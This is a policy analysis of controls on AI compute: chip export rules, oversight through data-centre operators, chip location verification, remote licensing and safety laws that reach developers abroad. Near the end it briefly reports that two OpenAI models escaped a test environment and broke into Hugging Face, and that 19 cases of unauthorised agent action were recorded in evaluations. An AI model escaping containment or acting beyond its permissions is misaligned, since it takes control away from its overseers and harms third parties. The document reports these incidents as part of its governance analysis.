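The critics could still prove right later in the decade. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* cites people familiar with the work who say DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's earlier attempts to train a model on them failed repeatedly. If V5 succeeds, Chinese hardware will have passed its most important test, though Huawei would still have to make enough chips.

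### Whether the United States will enforce the rule

The Commerce Department has given critics several reasons to doubt it. The Megaspeed investigation is two years old and unresolved. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the department let Nvidia relay Chinese companies' comments on the conditions for selling them chips. ChinaTalk also raises concerns about the rule's exemption for recommendation systems. ByteDance needs a lot of compute to recommend videos, and the department has to decide how strictly to check that the company uses its chips for nothing else.

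Trade has fallen, though, when governments have acted. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, so the overall fall was probably smaller.

Renting should be easier to police than smuggling. A cluster large enough for frontier training occupies a building that satellites can see, and its owner needs loans and new chips. Within days of the rule, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, and at least two server makers suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. Companies could become less cautious if the department approves most applications or punishes nobody.

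### Whether developers can replace the lost rentals

Some critics think controls only move demand elsewhere. Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe, and other Chinese companies are looking there and in the United States. The November rule applies in Europe too, and industry insiders told Hindustan Times that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find.

Data centres in the United States are a more serious gap, because the rule does not cover them. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that some Chinese companies probably rent computing power there already, but that most prefer third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on US soil.

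The largest possible replacement is a batch of about 600,000 H200s that Beijing was not allowing in from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report of 5 November. They would provide half as much compute as all the overseas rentals. Most of them may not have reached Hong Kong by then. Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China was $2.4 billion in the three months to October and less than half that in the previous quarter. Spread over 600,000 chips, the revenue from both quarters would be under $6,000 each, a fraction of the H100's release price. But any chips that have arrived are already under Chinese control, and Beijing can let them in whenever it decides that supplying its AI companies matters more than protecting its chipmakers' sales.

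## Control through data-centre operators and through the chips

Once chips are abroad, a government can also influence how developers use them by imposing duties on data-centre operators or by requiring chipmakers to build controls into the chips. Operators already have most of the records and shut-off controls they would need. Controls built into chips are newer, and the one that companies have begun to use reports only the chip's location.

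### What operators could do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that data-centre operators act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. An operator would protect its customers' models from theft, record how much computing power each customer used, check customers' claims about their work and cut off those who broke the rules.

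Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company asks a data-centre operator to rent it 20,000 H100s for three months. The operator would identify the company, ask what the chips were for and, if the planned run was above the threshold, ask for proof that the company had notified the government. During the rental, the operator would check whether the company was using the chips as it had said it would. If the company had said it would train several small models but seemed to be training one large one, the operator could demand an explanation, report the company or reduce its access.

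Few operators have sites this large, and each may serve several developers, so a government would have fewer companies to deal with. An operator can also disconnect a customer at any moment, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold.

The proposal is weakest where the operator and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or close partners. Heim and colleagues warn that both would then profit from fast progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for operators. Their scheme would also cover a company's use of its own chips, so developers could not avoid it by owning chips instead of renting them.

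### What an operator can see of a customer's work

Operators collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six operators and read the privacy policies of others to find out what they record.

| Information | Does the operator have it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details and network addresses | Yes, but a customer can falsify some of it | Who is renting |
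| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work resembles training or inference |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | Some operators collect it | A closer estimate of the compute used |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | What the developer is building |

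Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify, and they set a ceiling on the size of a training run:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × time.

A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the operator can rule out a run above the threshold on those chips without knowing what the customer is computing. With 20,000 H100s the maximum is about 3 × 10²⁶, and the operator would have to look more closely. The calculation covers only one operator's chips, and a customer may have others elsewhere. Operators would therefore need to share information, which American competition law may restrict.

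An operator can look for patterns that distinguish training from other work. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay steadily busy and exchange results at regular intervals, with little traffic to the outside world. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and commercial data centres are more varied. An error rate of 5% is also high for this purpose. If an operator checked 1,000 jobs, ten of them frontier training runs, and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 50 false alarms. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that the operator ask the customer for a declaration and investigate doubtful cases before reporting anyone.

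They judged that operators could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and inference, but pretraining has since lost importance. In the later stages of training, a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well, which can look much like serving users. An operator could still count the FLOP but would find it harder to tell what they were for.

Operators cannot normally read a customer's code or data, so they cannot tell whether a developer ran a safety test or what the model can do. Confidential computing might help. The chip runs a program in a sealed area that the operator cannot read, then issues a signed statement about what it ran. A developer could use this to prove, without revealing the model, that it ran a particular test. In 2024 the technique was not yet ready for this use, and a signed statement would not show whether the test was a good one.

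### Know-your-customer checks and the US proposals

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the identity checks in more detail. The scheme would apply only to customers using at least roughly as much compute as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so it would affect only a handful. The operator would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identity of anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least a quarter of it. It would check these against official registers, ask what the compute was for and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose.

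The operator would also report customers that showed warning signs listed by a government, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute than current frontier models need. Later, the government could require proof of safe development practices before a customer got access. The same checks could support both export controls and safety laws.

Egan and Heim advised against a complete ban on renting compute to Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would cost American cloud companies business and push China towards its own hardware, while supervised access would let the United States see what customers were doing and stop them if necessary. The November 2026 export rule is stricter than their proposal because it requires a licence and applies to far smaller amounts of compute.

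The history of banking suggests that such duties need enforcement. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers then split up their transactions to stay below the reporting limit. Compliance is also expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on measures against financial crime in 2022. Checks on large computing customers should cost far less because there are few such customers.

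The United States came close to adopting part of this scheme. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s. It also told American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the cloud requirement. They would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said the rules would harm privacy and American competitiveness and do little against cyberattacks. The rules also left out American customers, who could just as easily run a dangerous project.

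President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training. The revocation did not by itself end the identity checks, because they also rested on an order from Trump's first term. The checks now in force under the November 2026 export rule screen for Chinese ownership rather than dangerous models.

### How many foreign data centres have American operators

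A government can most easily impose duties on data-centre operators based in its own country. Richardson and colleagues estimated how much control this would give the United States. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for data-centre projects in 193 countries, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion, and recorded the operator of each.

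| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% |
| China | 8% | 5% |
| The host country, other than China | 10% | 11% |
| Any other country | 12% | almost none |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these account for almost half of the investment because they are much larger than average. Among projects described as being for AI, American companies operate 27% by number and 56% by value.

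Some projects' operators are unidentified, so the American share of value could be anywhere from 48%, if none of those operators is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among the investment whose operator is known, the share is about 75%.

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, American jurisdiction could extend to

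0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76,

or about three-quarters of the total. This treats investment as a measure of computing power, which is a rough approximation. Construction costs differ between countries, and large buyers get discounts. A dollar spent on an AI site also buys many more chips than a dollar spent on an ordinary cloud site, and some of the projects may never open. The search may have favoured American companies too, because the standard question asked about partnerships with large companies. Chinese projects are probably undercounted, since many are secret.

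Averages also hide the sites that matter most for a particular rule. Oracle, an American company, cancelled Tencent's lease after American officials raised concerns. But DayOne, which runs two of the large Johor sites, is based in Singapore, so Washington has to influence it through its supply of chips. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. But every AI project whose chips they could identify used American-designed ones.

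### The Gulf campuses

The American agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia combine control over operators with control over chips. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, of which Stargate UAE will take up one gigawatt. G42 owns the Stargate site, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it for OpenAI's use. The Emirates has authority over the land, but the United States can license the chips and give orders to both operators.

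Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund and plans to run data centres as well as own them. In November 2025, Humain and xAI announced plans for a 500-megawatt site in the kingdom. Where Humain operates the data centre, American control depends more on the chips.

In the same month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. IBS Electronics, a components supplier, describes the requirements as safeguards against re-export, resale and indirect access by unauthorised users. Each company's allotment would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, which running at a third of peak speed could do as much computation as Grok 4's training run in less than four months. But the allotment would be a small part of the two million H100-equivalents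 planned for Stargate UAE, so that site depends on further American approvals.

If G42 becomes a "U.S. company" to keep its approval under the July 2026 rule, the United States will have authority over the owner of the campus as well as its operators.

Stargate UAE was still under development in late 2026, the year its backers had planned to open the first 200 megawatts. If capacity is proportional to power, this first stage would hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents. It could match Grok 4's training compute in about three weeks, so it would be large enough for frontier training. American officials have presented the campus mainly as a base for serving users within 2,000 miles, which suggests it is meant for inference, but OpenAI could use the same chips for training.

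The published plans do not settle which it will do. An operator could tell the difference from its records, but here OpenAI is both an operator and the customer, the arrangement Heim and colleagues trust least. Oracle would be more independent, though it too would earn money from the work. The known conditions cover who may use the chips, so they would not require either company to report a dangerous training run.

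### Locating a chip by signal delay

Chips can provide a check on their location that does not depend on the operator's honesty. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity based on a secret cryptographic key. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

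Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and no reply can travel faster. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down.

The method gives only a maximum distance. Cables seldom run in a straight line, and equipment along the route adds delay, so the chip is usually closer than the calculation suggests. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided its key is still secret, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Johor, for example, so a reply that reaches a server in Johor in less than about 20 milliseconds cannot have come from China.

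According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

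Location checks could reduce chip smuggling, but they would not show who is using the chips. When a restricted developer rents chips in Johor, the chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so a location check would find nothing wrong. To identify who is renting computing power, governments still need the data-centre operator's records.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a tool for checking chips' locations, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 and has offered to all customers since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a small open-source program on each server sends data about the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. The program works with the H100's generation and later ones, but only chips from the two newest generations can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. EconoTimes'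 *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses signal delay to assess location. Nvidia has not explained how the checks will work during government audits.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to prove to the Bureau of Industry and Security which chips they had and where. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

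The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, apparently fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia could threaten to stop supplying that company, a serious penalty, but it would lose a customer each time it carried out the threat. A voluntary scheme may therefore be weakest in the cases that matter.

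### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted then that the Trump administration had discussed the act with Congress but had not endorsed it. Congressional leaders have since cleared it for the final package, Eastland reports, but it is not yet law.

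The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, a feature of the chip or regular inspections of the site where the chip is kept, and the department would choose among them. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not force chipmakers to add location tracking or remote shutdown. It would accept some of their existing security practices, and the department could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness. Chipmakers would have to report chips that had moved or changed users without permission.

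The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, that the company could track its chips. Foster concedes that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers suggests that at least a basic location check is practical.

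Nvidia has also played down the need for tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) quotes a company statement from October that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the capacity China already had. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought in.

Others think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this point is sound and applies to any audit. Rehman also argues that a year is too long to wait, but the year is a maximum, so the department could act sooner. It could also choose signal-delay checks instead of inspections. Infobae reports that these checks are the hardest option to evade and that CSET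 found them the cheapest.

### Remote licensing and other functions

A chip that reports its location will still work if someone smuggles it. Under remote licensing, the chip would also need a digital licence to run, which the chipmaker or a government would have to renew from time to time. If the chip turned up in the wrong country, or its owner broke the rules, the licence would lapse and the chip would stop working or slow down. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect.

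Researchers have also proposed chips that could not be connected in clusters above a certain size, so that buyers could use them for small jobs but not for frontier training. Another proposal is for chips to keep a tamper-resistant record of how much work they have done, which would help to verify a developer's claims or compliance with a treaty limit.

Remote licensing would matter most for a haven that already had a large stock of chips. If the United States capped the size of training runs, refusing to renew licences would take effect there as soon as the old ones expired, while refusing to ship more hardware would take years to have much effect. But the licensing function has to be in the chip when the buyer installs it, and chips sold without it would keep working until they wore out or became obsolete. The control would therefore become useful only gradually, as owners replaced their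 hardware. Even then, a determined state with a laboratory and enough time might find ways around it.

### Objections from buyers and host states

Both kinds of control give outsiders information that developers would prefer to keep private. A rival who saw when a company's chips were busy could infer that a new model was coming, and Fleet Intelligence sends data to Nvidia, which has invested in some of its customers' competitors. Heim and colleagues reply that operators already hold most of the necessary records and could pass them on only when they suspected a violation. They add that data-protection law mainly protects individuals, while their scheme concerns a few large companies. A signal-delay check reveals even less, because the server needs only the chip's identity and response time. These points answer the objection fairly well for records of quantity and location, but not for any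 scheme that lets an operator read code or data.

Security is a harder problem for remote licensing than for location checks. Someone who stole the keys to a licensing system could switch off data centres that hospitals, banks or armies relied on, and a software fault could do the same. Designers could reduce the danger by dividing the keys among several parties or making chips slow down instead of stopping, but could not remove it. The Chip Security Act avoids most of this risk because, as Infobae notes, it would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Tracking software can also have flaws, but an attacker who broke into it would gain information rather than control of the chips.

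Buyers may also turn to other suppliers. According to Parameter, an investment site, Beijing has warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its products and, after security reviews, has stopped Chinese technology companies from buying them. Other governments could also decide that the chips are a security risk, and a Chinese chipmaker could advertise chips that Washington cannot track, though for now it would have few to sell. This objection will be stronger if Chinese production catches up, and it is stronger against a chip that Washington can switch off than against one it can only locate.

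Customers can change operators more easily than chips. If American cloud companies had to report on their foreign customers and foreign cloud companies did not, some customers would move to a local company. Heim and colleagues expect the riskiest projects to be among the first to move. They suggest that the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that impose similar duties on operators. That would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips, and their chipmakers would lose some sales.

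Host states have their own reason to object, because a foreign government would gain power over computing on their soil. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because the agreements did not protect Europeans' privacy. The American order that made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide in 2026 will have strengthened the fear that Washington might use such powers suddenly. Heim and colleagues suggest a compromise for operators' records. The operator would report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would share some of the information with the United States.

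No similar compromise exists yet for remote licensing. The United States could share control of the licences with the host state, but if either could renew them alone, a haven would keep its chips running. If both had to agree, the United States could still shut down the host's data centres by refusing. A host might accept this in return for chips it could not otherwise buy, as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted weaker conditions. A country that already has its chips has much less reason to agree.

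## Safety laws that apply wherever a model was trained

A government with no power over chips or data-centre operators can still set conditions on the AI models that companies offer to its residents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers any general-purpose model on sale in Europe, even one trained in a country without AI rules.

### Which jurisdictions bind frontier developers

As of early December 2026, the EU, California, South Korea and China have binding rules in force for developers of advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three American states with frontier AI laws, but New York's and Illinois's take effect only in January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* finds that the three laws differ in how fast developers must report incidents and whether they need outside audits.

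| Law | In force | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
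| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same thresholds, plus a connection to New York | Similar to California's, but with registration and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry |
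| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China | Control content, and pass a security assessment if the service could sway public opinion |

Some of these duties are light. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. China's measures mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public, and they have no compute threshold. California lets developers design their own safeguards but makes them disclose the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules.

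Most other countries have guidance rather than law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter as markets or regulators but have no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen address at least three of the four subjects studied (risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Binding duties fall mainly on companies that use AI, often under older laws. This may change, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers.

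The United States, where most frontier developers are based, still has no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Tennessee, home of xAI's Colossus 2, has no frontier safety law either, so judged by state law alone, it is as much a regulatory haven as the United Arab Emirates.

The federal government has instead relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no legal requirement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord calls for controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs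 met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

### Whether federal law will override the states

The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts. In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. None of these is a statute, so California's law stands unless a court or Congress overrides it.

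Political pressure has worked better. Utah's HB 286 would have covered models and companies of the same size as California's law does. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress has been more protective of states' power to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its original version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed overriding only state laws weaker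 than the federal one.

Either version would give developers in Tennessee duties they do not have now. Overriding the state laws without adding federal duties would instead make the whole country a haven.

### What connects a law to a developer abroad

A state needs some connection to a developer in order to regulate that developer. For the EU, South Korea and China, the connection is mainly their domestic market. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the EU's rules cover companies outside Europe if they supply AI systems to the European market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output. South Korea's law covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, and large foreign companies must appoint a local agent. China can block foreign services that do not follow its rules.

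New York's law applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The law would therefore cover a model that a company trained in Abu Dhabi and offers to New Yorkers.

California's law does not mention where training takes place. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state, so they would still have to report to California even if they trained every model abroad. The state's authority over companies elsewhere is less certain. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever the farm was. That ruling supports state regulation of sales, but it offers less support for requiring reports on models that are not sold in the state.

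The compute and revenue thresholds in these laws determine which developers have duties, but a state has no authority over a company with no connection to it. An Emirati developer with no American customers, staff or property could meet both of California's thresholds and still ignore the law.

### A model trained in a haven and sold in Europe

Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Grok 4 in Abu Dhabi over about three months. The run passes the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two days. If the company never offers the model in Europe, the European Commission has little basis for intervening. If the company plans to sell the model there, it may have to notify the Commission before training starts, because it already knows how large the run will be. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

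Before the model goes on sale, the company must appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the Commission's AI Office. It must also document the model, test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. It has the same duties as a developer in Paris, even though the Emirates has no AI law.

Once the model is on sale, the AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can also restrict the model's availability and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

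If the company refuses to cooperate, European officials cannot enter its data centre in Abu Dhabi. They may not be able to collect a fine either, unless the company has money or property in Europe. But they can order the company to withdraw the model, and European businesses would have to stop buying it. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that revenue would cost nearly seven times as much each year as a single maximum fine.

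The Commission has only begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In these, it asked leading developers about safety, security and outside evaluation, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains.

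European duties could also make a model safer for people elsewhere, but researchers disagree about how often this will happen. Schwab and colleagues describe the view that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model for each market costs too much. Both views are partly right, because a developer can limit some measures to Europe but not others. A developer that tests a model for Europe has tested it for everyone, and it cannot protect the weights from theft in only one region. But it can switch off a filter on the model's answers for customers outside Europe.

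### Training-compute thresholds

Legislators used training compute thresholds to identify risky models before anyone knew what the models could do. Developers can calculate training compute in advance, and for years it predicted a model's ability fairly well. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the thresholds kept the burden on a few large companies, which regulators could track through their chips and electricity.

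The compute thresholds are rough choices. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research shows that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 used that figure to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is low enough to cover GPT-4 itself.

Changes in how developers build models have made compute a worse guide to risk. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by trial and error to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered the smaller model.

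New York deals with part of this problem by counting the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and trial-and-error training after the first stage. But a regulator still has to decide what else to count, such as the compute used when a developer has one model write training data for another, restarts a failed run or lets an AI system discover a more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that states could decide differently, so a model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another.

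A developer can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but thresholds based on training compute do miss this kind of improvement.

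Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold every year. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, the estimate of Ho and colleagues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take a tenth as much after

t = ln(10) / ln(2.8),

or about 2.2 years. A developer could then build it without crossing even the European threshold. At MIRI's median estimate of 16-fold a year, this would take ten months.

Compute thresholds still capture the newest large models, because the biggest training runs keep growing. They mostly miss small models that are good at one dangerous task and later models that match older frontier models with less compute. The EU can cover some of these, since the Commission may designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Commission would first have to find out about the model, which is harder if the developer is abroad and had no duty to report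 it.

### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying safety laws to large AI developers rather than to particular models. The laws would cover a company if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They expect five to ten American companies to qualify. The United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too quickly for regulators to write rules for each one.

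A law of this kind would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI made it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. It could also cover risks that are not tied to a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. It also suits cross-border enforcement because a company's spending counts wherever it takes place, so an American developer could not get below the threshold by training in the Emirates.

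The proposal also has gaps. A small company that copied a stronger model or found a much cheaper method could build something dangerous without spending enough to be covered. A developer could also divide its work among several companies, so the law would need to add up the spending of affiliates, as New York's law does with revenue. The legislature would still need a connection to the developer, so it could not regulate a foreign company with no local business.

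In California and New York, the heavier duties depend on both a company's revenue and a model's training compute. The revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up that had raised $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. A developer working in secret in a haven might also have ample funding but little revenue. A spending test would be more likely to catch such companies.

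### What market rules miss

Rules that depend on sales work poorly when a developer never sells its model, or when a developer with no local staff or property gives its model away.

| Law | Model used only inside a company | Open weights from a developer with no local presence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Clear duties if the developer also offers the model in Europe, otherwise uncertain | Duties on paper, and orders to European companies that use the model |
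| California and New York | Regular risk summaries from large developers | A lawsuit, with little chance of enforcing the judgment |
| South Korea | Little, unless the model affects Korean users or the Korean market | Pressure on Korean companies that use the model |
| China | Nothing under the generative AI measures, which cover only public services | Blocking of download sites and control of Chinese services built on the model |
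| White House Accord | A voluntary promise by six companies | Nothing |

A model that a company uses only internally can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of unauthorised action by AI agents across ten evaluation runs. A company could also use an unreleased model to attack rivals or to build the model's successor.

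The AI Act is unclear about models that a company uses only internally. Under its preamble, these models are exempt if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties. Ansari cites legal research that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but notes that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply in practice. Even on the broadest reading of the Act, the EU would need some connection to the company.

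California and New York are more explicit, requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. This gives the states some warning about a model that a San Francisco company trains and uses in Abu Dhabi. But the company writes the summary itself, and the penalties are small. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, less than an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate.

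Federal law could go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new draft of the FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes speed limits on such work, which would bind Amodei's own company, Anthropic, as well as its competitors. If Congress applied these rules to American companies wherever they work, those companies could not avoid them by moving a project to a foreign data centre.

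Foreign safety laws could do little about an Emirati company that used a model only within the UAE and didn't sell access to it. Because the model would bring in no sales to pay for its computing power, only states, very rich investors and companies with income from other products could avoid the laws this way.

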